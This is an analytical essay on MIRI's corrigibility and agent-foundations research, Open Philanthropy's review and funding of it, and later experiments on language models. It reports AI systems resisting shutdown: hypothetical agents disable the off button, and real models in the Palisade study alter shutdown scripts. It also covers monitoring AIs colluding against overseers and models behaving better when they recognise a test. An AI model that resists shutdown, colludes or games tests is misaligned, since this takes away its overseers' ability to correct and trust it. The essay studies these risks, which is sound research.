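Yudkowsky saw early that correction would be a problem. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he recalled realising that he needed a "correctable utility function", one that stayed correctable as the agent changed itself. The fullest early attempt to define one is *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong. They studied the simplest form of correction, a button people press to tell the agent to shut down.

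Suppose an agent gets 10 points if it keeps running and 2 if its operators shut it down. For 1 point it can disable the button. Let p be the probability that the operators will press it. The agent's expected scores are:

Leave the button alone: 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p

Disable the button: 10 − 1 = 9

The agent disables the button whenever p is greater than 1/8, even if it does not fear death or dislike its operators. It has the most reason to interfere when they are most likely to want to stop it.

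Armstrong's remedy, utility indifference, compensates the agent for what it loses by being shut down. If the operators press the button, the agent gets 8 extra points, so shutdown is worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as running. Leaving the button alone is now worth 10 whatever p is, and disabling it is worth 9, so the agent no longer has a motive to disable it.

The payment has to be exactly right. With 9 extra points, shutdown would be worth 11, and the agent might behave alarmingly to get its operators to press the button. With only 6, it would be worth 8, and the agent would disable the button whenever p was above 1/2. A fixed payment also goes wrong when circumstances change. If running becomes worth 15, the payment must rise to 13. In general, the payment after an action a must be

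C(a) = E(score if running, after a) − E(score if shut down, after a)

where E means the agent's own expectation. Adding C(a) to the shutdown score makes the agent's total expectation equal to E(score if running, after a), and p drops out. The agent therefore plans as though nobody will ever press the button.

This gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the wire to the button is fraying and a repair would cost 0.1 points. The agent expects 9.9 if it repairs the wire and 10 if it doesn't, so it lets the wire break. For the same reason, an agent building a successor will leave out the button if that saves any effort. It will also ignore damage that happens only after a shutdown. It might set up a factory that scores 11 if it keeps running but −50 if it stops suddenly, because a sudden stop wrecks the machinery. The payment for a shutdown then rises to 61, so the agent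 expects 11 either way and goes ahead.

Designers could reward the agent for keeping the shutdown button working, but they would need to foresee every other way the button could fail. Soares and his co-authors wanted an agent that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes a button press, passes these properties on to any agent it builds, and otherwise does its job. They did not find a utility function that met all these conditions. The calculation is still useful because it shows that removing a motive to resist correction is much easier than creating a motive to keep correction possible.

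### Agents that defer, do not compare, or rank

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), tried to give the agent an incentive to accept correction. Their agent does not know exactly what the person wants, so it treats her attempt to switch it off as information about that. Suppose an action is equally likely to help her by 10 points or to harm her by 10, and she knows which. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. Waiting, and letting her switch the agent off if the action is harmful, is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The agent leaves the switch working because its expected score is higher if she can use it.

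That reason weakens as the agent becomes more confident. If it is sure that the action helps, or that the person makes mistakes, it gains nothing by waiting. It also needs the sort of assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann described to interpret the person's behaviour. An agent that began with the wrong assumptions could become confidently wrong and ignore the switch.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a different remedy in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). An ordinary utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, but Thornley's agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It prefers five coins to three before an early shutdown, and ten to eight after a long run, but has no preference between a short run and a long one, even if a coin is added to one of them. In the button example, giving up a point to disable the button leaves the agent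 with 9 instead of 10 if it keeps running, and 1 instead of 2 if the attempt fails and it shuts down. The agent is worse off at each length and doesn't value the longer run as compensation, so it doesn't try to disable the button.

Thornley and colleagues have trained small agents to behave roughly like this in simple grid worlds, by reducing the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length of run. This is progress on removing the motive to resist shutdown. But using resources to repair the shutdown button would also leave the agent worse off at each length, so the designers must still make the repair part of its task.

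Aran Nayebi, who had also proved the limits on agreement between people and AI, proposes a repair in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). He replaces the single goal with five scores: deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing the task. Each score outweighs all those after it. If the task can earn at most 10 points and making the switch unusable loses 100, no success at the task can make up for disabling the switch. The agent also has a reason to fix a broken wire to the switch. Nayebi proved that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game, and gave limits on the chance of failure when the agent has learned its scores imperfectly.

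Under a strict ranking, an agent that can always make the switch slightly safer may guard it forever and never start work, unless the score for the switch stops rising at some point. Someone must also define deference and truthfulness well enough for the agent to learn them, though these are far smaller parts of human values than CEV was meant to capture. Nayebi also proved that no procedure can decide, for an arbitrary agent that an attacker has altered, whether it will ever stop being corrigible. Like Rice's theorem, this result is a reason to choose a design that people can check.

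### What models do when people switch them off

Researchers can now observe how trained systems respond to a real shutdown mechanism. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of the non-profit Palisade Research gave language models simple mathematics problems. Partway through, the models were told that a script would soon shut down the computer they were working on. Some models changed or disabled the script so that they could finish, and a few sometimes did so even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown, while others almost always allowed it.

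These models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and their training had rewarded finishing tasks. They had probably not calculated the value of staying switched on. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated a version of the test that same year and found that the resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Palisade's researchers found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in every model.

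In the models of 2025 and 2026, resistance to shutdown varies by model and often depends on small changes in wording. This fits confusion about instructions better than a settled wish to survive, but either is a problem for an engineer who needs to stop a machine. The tests are also short and artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

The results give some support to the early worry about correction, since a system with work to finish may interfere with its off switch even if nobody has given it a goal of surviving. They give less support to the early remedies, because developers have reduced the problem mostly with training and clearer instructions, and nobody knows where in a trained network to add a compensating 8 points.

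## How outside reviewers judged the programme, and by what criteria

Few donors can tell whether a paper on Löb's theorem will make a future AI safer. They couldn't rely on the usual signs of quality either, because MIRI was not part of a university and its research didn't fit an established academic field. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an organisation that recommends large charitable grants, asked twelve experts to help it judge the work.

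### Five results and twelve reviewers

MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. All of them belonged to highly reliable agent design.

| Result | Subject | Reviewers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | How a proof-checking system can reason about its own kind of proof | Impressive, but nobody had tried it in an application |
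| "Optimal Predictors" (unfinished draft) | Good estimates of answers that are too costly to compute | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Probabilities for mathematical claims that respect the logical links between them | Competent but unexciting |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Learning from past frequencies when answers may arrive very late | Adds little, and one reviewer found gaps in the proofs |
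| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Both kinds of reasoning about mathematical claims in one method | No external review |

Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano might have worked on, since he was one of its advisers. The review therefore excluded the 2013 and 2014 papers on tiling agents, probabilistic logic and cooperation between programs.

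Four of the twelve reviewers were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers: Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, a machine-learning researcher. Two of these advisers read each of the four written results. The other eight reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. None of the eight saw logical induction, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation of it and wrote their own reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

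### What the reviewers objected to

Open Philanthropy published anonymous reviews of the three finished papers. Soares (2016) answered them point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*.

The paper on HOL, a system in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, did best. In it, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar showed how HOL could reason about its own proofs, as a self-modifying program might need to. The external reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done this. But nobody had yet tried the method on a self-modifying program, and the reviewer warned it might fail at a larger scale. Soares agreed, and said the follow-up work was going slowly because HOL needed further development.

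One of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that the Löbian obstacle mattered. The adviser expected that it would not stop real agents, because they would use logic when it was useful and rules of thumb the rest of the time. Soares replied that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates an ideal that doesn't work. But he accepted that people mostly trust themselves successfully, which makes the adviser's doubt more reasonable than Soares's reply suggests.

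"Inductive Coherence" gives a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims. For example, if two claims cannot both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1. One external reviewer thought MIRI's researchers were intelligent but had "no real computer science sensibilities", and found their research problems unexciting. Another wanted a natural example in which the method gives sensible probabilities and older methods do not, and complained that the method searches through all proofs, which takes exponential time. Soares admitted that the lack of examples was a weakness, but defended the slowness by comparing the method with earlier ideals such as Solomonoff induction, the way of learning used in AIXI, which no computer can carry out.

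An adviser made the more basic objection that the same paper's guarantees cover only what a reasoner eventually gets right. A system running on a limited computer could meet them and still be certain of something it had not proved. Another might miss many patterns and still be perfectly safe, because it was as uncertain as it should be. The adviser preferred research such as double Q-learning, which corrects a popular training method that makes systems overestimate their prospects. Soares also thought this kind of work was valuable, but expected machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

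The paper on delayed learning had the worst reception. One external reviewer found several gaps in the proof of its main result but suspected that considerable effort would close them. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor published clarifications. A second external reviewer thought the paper added very little to existing knowledge because its setting was too general to support a useful result. Soares agreed with nearly all of that review.

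His main defence was that neither of the last two papers was compelling alone. The simplest way to respect logical links turned out to be incompatible with the simplest way to learn from frequencies, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction. External reviewers who read one paper at a time, without the later result, could not have seen this.

The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought a supervised student would do substantially more in that time. But a supervisor often gives the student a well-posed problem, while MIRI's researchers had to work out what their problems were, and the comparison takes little account of that work.

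On relevance, the advisers generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety. Some thought that solving them would be helpful but hard. They agreed most strongly that the research was unlikely to be useful if people built transformative AI (AI that profoundly changes society) within 20 years using deep learning. Ten of those years have passed and the leading systems all use deep learning, so the scenario the advisers considered least favourable to the research now looks the most probable.

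### A forecast of bad reviews

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led Open Philanthropy's investigation, asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave these probabilities for the external reviewers' opinions.

| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| Optimal Predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% |
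| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | 57% | 35% |

He was roughly right that the reception would be lukewarm, and he foresaw the complaint that the last paper ignored standard simplifications. He was wrong about the HOL paper. He had given it only a one-in-ten chance of impressing its external reviewer, and it did. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone thought the delayed-learning result was incorrect, apart from misprints.

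MIRI also warned Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably not be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that was true, poor reviews were weak evidence that the research was bad. Suppose reviewers are unimpressed by good research 80% of the time and by bad research 95% of the time. One poor review should then lower a 50% estimate that the research is good only to about 46%.

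In comments that Soares published with his own, Yudkowsky questioned whether reviewers should look for impressive mathematics. He thought a difficult proof was usually a sign that researchers were still confused. In his view, the techniques that eventually made a real AI safe would probably have "very simple cores", and would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years. He counted it as progress when a researcher stated a problem clearly enough for others to see that it was unsolved. For instance, Armstrong's first proposal for compensating an agent for being shut down had failed, but anyone who understood why would no longer think an off switch was simple.

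Some important ideas may well develop this way, but that helps a donor very little, because an idea that looks obvious may not be important.

### Two grants

If the review had gone well, Open Philanthropy would have considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Instead, it recommended a single grant of $500,000. Several of its reasons had little to do with the five results. MIRI had been writing about the problem of giving an AI the right goals since 2001, when very few others were, and had inspired or helped other researchers. Some of its staff were starting a second agenda based on machine learning, which Open Philanthropy might like better. Open Philanthropy also meant part of the money to recognise the time that MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

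Open Philanthropy also had doubts about its own verdict. Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. But Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole problem.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant, $3.75 million over three years, which it expected to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was as excited. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it was less worried that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

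In the example above, reviewers are impressed by good research 20% of the time and by bad research only 5% of the time, so one enthusiastic review raises the chance that the research is good from 50% to 80%. That review should count for less if many other people have already reviewed the research, because if twelve people independently review bad research, there is a 46% chance that at least one will be impressed.

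Open Philanthropy made the larger grant even though most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. It had become more confident of a weaker claim, that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, partly because the research was so different from other work on safety.

### How Dewey reached ten per cent

Dewey gave his own figures in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, published the same year. They form a chain.

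1. He thought there was about a 25% chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI systems. He put a question mark after this number.
2. He gave a chance of about 20% that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned systems, if they had done little other research on alignment.
3. He reduced this to about 10% because he expected people to do other research that might leave the theory with little to add.

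All three figures are about whether the theory would be useful if it reached maturity, and leave out whether anyone could finish it in time. If the chance of finishing were one in five, for example, the overall chance that the research would significantly help would be 2%.

Dewey's first reason for doubt was that he had found no case in which a complete description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. He also thought a practical approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

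The small number of AI researchers who supported the work lowered his estimate further. Learning to reason from humans then accounted for most of the drop from 20% to 10%. He did not go below 10% because MIRI's staff, whose thinking about AI risk he respected, were much more hopeful. He said their views deserved more than a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his.

### How the criteria can mislead

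Whether similar research has succeeded before depends on what counts as a success. Dewey looked for cases where a complete theory of an AI system had helped and found none. Soares replied that probability theory helps machine learning researchers justify their methods, and he expected a theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

A commenter on Dewey's essay pointed to temporal logic, which programmers use when several processes share the same data. It lets them state exactly that any process that requests a resource will eventually get it. Temporal logic covers only a small part of a program's design, and not its speed or appearance, but it makes one common kind of mistake easier to avoid. If a theory of reasoning could help in the same limited way, Dewey's demand for a complete description was too strict.

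Dewey also accepted that people might not have tried hard enough to apply such theories. He suggested using MIRI's ideas to look for failures in existing systems such as AlphaGo, which has to estimate the results of calculations too long to finish. Finding one this way would have been better evidence than another historical comparison.

Expert opinion is hard to use when few experts have studied the subject closely. Dewey believed that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, mainly because a few philosophers who had seriously examined it thought so. He attributed most other philosophers' lack of interest to social dynamics and poor communication. He mostly rejected that explanation for AI researchers' lack of interest, because the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as corrigibility, had interested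 AI researchers.

One commenter pointed out that all four advisers either came from machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, so they might share a blind spot. Another replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano. The first commenter then named eight other people who knew it well, but three of them had since joined MIRI. In a small field, the people who understand the work best are often those who already believed in it enough to spend years on it, and sceptics may have left before they understood it.

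Solving sub-problems may be weak evidence of overall progress, because most of the difficulty may lie in those that remain. Suppose a problem has ten parts, of which nine need one year of work each and the tenth needs 991. Researchers who solve the first nine have finished 90% of the parts but 0.9% of the work. Logical induction shows that MIRI could solve a hard problem it had set itself, but not how much of the total difficulty that problem contained.

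A lack of results is just as hard to interpret. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* models a person who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality. A failure may mean the approach is bad or the problem is hard, so the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. A funder who abandons every approach that has not yet worked will therefore sometimes abandon a good one.

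Comparing the research with its alternatives is also difficult because the alternatives may be untested too. Dewey halved his estimate mainly because of an approach that, by his own account, researchers had done little work on. Even a correct ranking does not show where extra money will do the most good. If one approach has a 60% chance of success and an independent one has 10%, pursuing both gives a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Funding the weaker approach then helps more than adding a team to the stronger one, if that team would only raise its chance to 62%. Dewey recognised a version of this when he wrote that if learning from humans turned out to have serious problems, he would be more pessimistic about alignment in general but more optimistic that MIRI's theory would be needed.

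The last criterion, neglect by others, counts both for and against the research. Dewey thought Open Philanthropy's money could make a real difference because few other donors or researchers were likely to support this work. But he had already treated the lack of supporters as a sign that the work was less promising. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size to keep producing evidence about whether its theory would apply. A commenter thought that even a 10% chance of being instrumental in humanity's survival would justify hiring everyone available. Choosing between these views requires some idea of what another year of research is likely to achieve.

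### A model for problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple model for problems where nobody knows even roughly how much work a solution would take, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. By contrast, people can roughly estimate the work needed to give every child a laptop.

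He assumes that a problem has a difficulty D, measured in resources such as years of research. People solve it when they have spent D, and not before. If they do not know D even to within a factor of ten, he suggests spreading their belief evenly on a logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. D is then as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000. Before work starts, the chance of success by the time people have spent z is

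ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Each doubling of the total effort therefore adds the same amount to the chance of success. If people have already spent z without success, they can rule out every difficulty below z. The chance that they will succeed before the total reaches z′ is now

ln(z′/z) / ln(y/z)

Suppose 100 researcher-years have not solved a problem, and that it might take anything up to 100,000 in total, with every order of magnitude in that range equally likely. The chance of solving it in the next 100 researcher-years is then ln 2 / ln 1000, or about 10%. The upper limit is a guess, but the answer does not depend strongly on it.

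| Highest plausible difficulty (researcher-years) | Chance that the next 100 years succeed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.5% |
| 10,000,000 | 6% |

Raising the limit by a factor of 10,000 makes success only five times less likely. Someone who thinks the problem might be very hard still has to allow a reasonable chance that it is much easier.

The model also quantifies the argument from neglect. With a limit of 100,000 years, one more year of research has about a 0.14% chance of solving the problem after 100 years of research. After 10,000 years, the chance is about 0.004%, some 33 times lower.

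The model gives a very rough idea of what Open Philanthropy was buying with its 2017 grant. At the price of the hiring plan it had turned down the year before, $3.75 million would pay for 10 to 15 researcher-years. Suppose all of it went to agent foundations, that MIRI and others had already spent 100 researcher-years on the problem, and that the model's upper limit is 100,000. The grant would then have a 1.4% to 2% chance of completing the theory. Multiplying this by Dewey's 10% gives a chance of between one in 700 and one in 500 that the grant leads to a theory that significantly helps. Some donors would find this negligible, while others would think it a bargain if human survival might depend on the result. The calculation shows how the judgements combine, but it should not decide the matter, because the 100 years and the upper limit are both assumptions.

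Cotton-Barratt described several cases in which the model fails. If a problem includes 1,000 years of predictable work as well as the uncertain part, nobody can solve it in less. If people know a slow method that would certainly work after 100,000 years, much of the probability should be near that figure. People can also often tell that a solution is not close, and his example was fusion, which an extra $100 will certainly not solve today.

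Two further assumptions matter for MIRI. The first is that the problem has a solution. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that it is impossible should reduce the 10% in the example to 5%. If the next 100 years bring no success, the chance that it is impossible rises only to about 53%, so even a century of failure would not settle the question. The second is that partial work has no value, whereas most of MIRI's defenders hoped that an incomplete theory would at least make people less confused.

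A related model uses the Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very difficult cases. Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had suggested it for the difficulty of building general AI. After z years without success, the chance of success in the next year is about α/z, where α measures how quickly problems of this kind tend to be solved. If α is 1, doubling the effort solves the problem half the time, and if it is 0.15, about 10% of the time. People could estimate α from a very broad class of solved problems, but Cotton-Barratt thought it would usually be easier to name a plausible upper limit.

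### Counting person-years

Olah, one of the 2016 advisers, later drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem, to impossible. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) tries to put numbers on this scale.

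| Undertaking | Estimated person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP, still unsolved | 3,000–6,000 so far | 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment | 3,600–27,000 so far | 25 years |

Most of these figures are rough estimates from chatbots. The chatbots' estimates for AI safety differed several-fold, and the essay gives no clear reason for the difference. Its central estimate of the work done so far is about 10,000 person-years, and its guess is that this is 10% to 20% of the work needed, which would make the total 50,000 to 100,000. The lowest and highest estimates of the work done so far would widen that range to between 18,000 and 270,000.

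Cotton-Barratt's model estimates the chance of success without requiring anyone to guess how much of the work is complete. If people have spent 10,000 person-years on alignment, and the problem might be as difficult as Apollo, which took about 3.5 million person-years, the next 10,000 have about a 12% chance of solving it. This is close to the result for 100 researcher-years in the earlier example, but it takes 100 times as much work.

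The share of work completed may be a poor guide to the time remaining, as the history of rocketry shows. According to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, rocket engineers had done about 27,000 person-years of relevant work by 1954, less than 1% of the eventual total. The Moon landing came 15 years later, because the American government paid for an enormous increase in effort. Most informed observers in 1954 would have said it was decades or even generations away.

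Counting person-years also gives everyone's work equal weight. In the steam-engine estimate, boiler inspectors account for about two-thirds of the total, while the scientists who developed thermodynamics account for at most 8%. Yet according to the essay, most of thermodynamics was necessary for making steam engines properly safe. A similar count for AI could make a vital theory look like a minor part of the work.

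Many supporters of agent foundations place alignment near P versus NP on Olah's scale. They think it needs an abstract advance that only a few people are working towards, and that much of the other research will not help to control a superintelligence. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* finds this somewhat implausible, because safety in most fields comes from layering many precautions and patching the holes. If the supporters are right, the relevant measure of past effort is the much smaller number of person-years spent looking for the missing theory. Under Cotton-Barratt's model, another year of that search is more likely to succeed than another year in a field that has already had 10,000 person-years of work, if the theory exists.

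## Whether a theory of ideal agents fits the AI that was built

A finished theory would still have to apply to the machines people build. Developers of the leading systems of 2026 train a large neural network to predict text, then adjust it by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks approve of. They don't write down a goal for it, and no part of the trained network is labelled as its utility function. Researchers can only learn by experiment whether such a system behaves like the agents in MIRI's theory.

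### Do a model's choices fit a utility function?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would have led a supporter in 2013 to expect very capable systems to choose as if they maximised expected utility, however they were built. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed each model many pairs and asked which event it would prefer, swapping the order in case that affected the answer.

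A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each event an average utility μ and a spread σ. The chance that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. If the averages are equal, the chance is 50%. If x's average is one point higher and both spreads are 0.7, it is about 84%.

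This formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. One test measured how often a model's preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model with fixed utilities would never produce a cycle, and one choosing at random would produce one in a quarter of triples. The largest models did so in fewer than 1% of triples. The value larger models gave a gamble was also closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

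Some of the values that emerged were unintended. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In their answers to questions, larger models also accepted future changes to their values less readily, as MIRI's work on corrigibility would suggest, but they were not resisting an actual change.

One result that fits the ideal badly is that GPT-4o discounted delayed money hyperbolically, as people tend to do. Hyperbolic discounting described larger models better than smaller ones. Suppose an agent values a payment n months away at 1/(1 + n) of its full amount. Offered $1,000 now or $1,500 in a month, it takes the $1,000, because the later payment is worth only $750 to it. If both payments are a year further off, it values them at about $77 and $107, so it plans to wait. When the year is up, it takes the $1,000 instead. Such an agent has a reason to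 restrict its own future choices, unlike the self-approving agents that MIRI's researchers were trying to define.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether the measured preferences motivate a model to do anything. They first repeated the measurement on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Three other models judged pairs of the resulting texts without seeing what the sponsor had offered.

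| Version tested | Compared with | How often the judges preferred the tested version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Across the 28 combinations of model and task, a preferred outcome never reliably improved the work, but a plain appeal for effort reliably improved it in 25. The models could therefore do better work, and the judges could recognise it. Perhaps the models did not believe in the sponsor, but it would then be odd that harmful outcomes made their work worse.

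How researchers measure preferences also matters. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from a model's choices among risky actions describe its later actions much better than the preferences it states. A utility function may therefore usefully summarize what a model does in one kind of situation, even if it does not carry over to another.

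A supporter of the theory could have predicted the growing coherence, which would have surprised a critic who expected trained systems to be a collection of unrelated habits. But Omohundro's argument about goal-driven systems applies only to an agent that acts to get what it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman's models ranked outcomes consistently but did nothing extra to bring about the ones they preferred, which is closer to what Karnofsky hoped for from a tool.

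### Choosing against a copy

The 2014 agenda included the question of how a program should choose when its choice is evidence about something it cannot affect. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. In the version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), a transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put in the million only if it expected you to take the closed box alone.

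Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence of what the predictor did. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so you should take one. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, because the money is already there or not and the second box adds $1,000 either way. Yudkowsky and Soares gave MIRI's own answer in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Their agent chooses as though it were setting the result of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning takes place, including in an exact copy of itself. It therefore takes one box and cooperates with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

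Two customers' AI agents may well run on the same model, so an agent may have to deal with a copy of itself, which people seldom do. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play the prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine went from always betraying at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o betrayed essentially every time.

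The models' written reasoning suggests why. Many treated the similarity score s as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. With the earlier payoffs, each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets $3 and the other gets nothing. If a player who does not match you always betrays, cooperating is worth 2s dollars on average and betraying is worth $1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. If a player who does not match you does the opposite of what you do, betraying is worth s + 3(1 − s) dollars on average, and the threshold rises to 75%.

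Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini always betrayed, sometimes giving the causal decision theorist's argument that it could not affect the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time when the similarity was 80%, but never when it was 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic found in its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. This is little evidence for or against MIRI's functional decision theory, since the two theories usually agree. Emery Cooper examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully give the evidential answer, excluding some as confounded. Cooper found that functional decision theory also recommends the evidential answer on 13 of the remaining 17.

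A supporter in 2013 could have foreseen that copies would meet and that standard causal reasoning would make them betray each other. Most of these models cooperated without a finished theory, perhaps because their training text includes decades of argument about such puzzles. But they are bad at judging when to cooperate. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, so a rival could exploit them by claiming to be similar. A good theory would explain what counts as evidence of similarity.

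### Programs that read each other's code

MIRI's FairBot cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied language models in a similar setting, where each player submits a program that can read the other's. They first gave models 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' descriptive class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

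Agents based on the model Kimi K2 then wrote their own programs and revised them over ten rounds, seeing the opponent's previous program each time. Some had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Their programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first round. In the prisoner's dilemma they soon settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

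Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers displaced both. None of these programs proved anything about its opponent, so the experiment shows that models can use open code, but not that they need MIRI's method to do so.

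Researchers have meanwhile found a different use for the mathematics. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues put the theory of FairBot-like programs with limited resources into a form that a computer can check. They also extended it to players who have only partial information about each other, such as which company made them. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation.

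They regard this as a warning. Developers want AI systems to monitor one another, and two systems that each gain by reporting the other are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the systems cooperate, they are colluding against their overseers. A supporter in 2014 would have counted cooperation by proof as a success, but its most practical lesson may be that developers should limit what their AI systems can learn about each other. The experiments used simple programs, so nobody yet knows how well this lesson applies to language models.

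### When a model recognises a test

The early warnings could be right even if the mathematics never describes a real system. Yudkowsky warned in 2013 that tests are weak evidence of how a system will behave when conditions change. This problem is more serious if the system can tell a test from real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, its testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of only 0.5%.

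Some direct evidence of this comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the model behaved worse in some cases when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Anthropic (2026) again examined "evaluation awareness" when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. The Sonnet 4.5 result supports the early warning, but it also gives some support to Amodei's hope for transparency, because the researchers found the relevant activity by looking inside the model.

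### The break-in at Hugging Face

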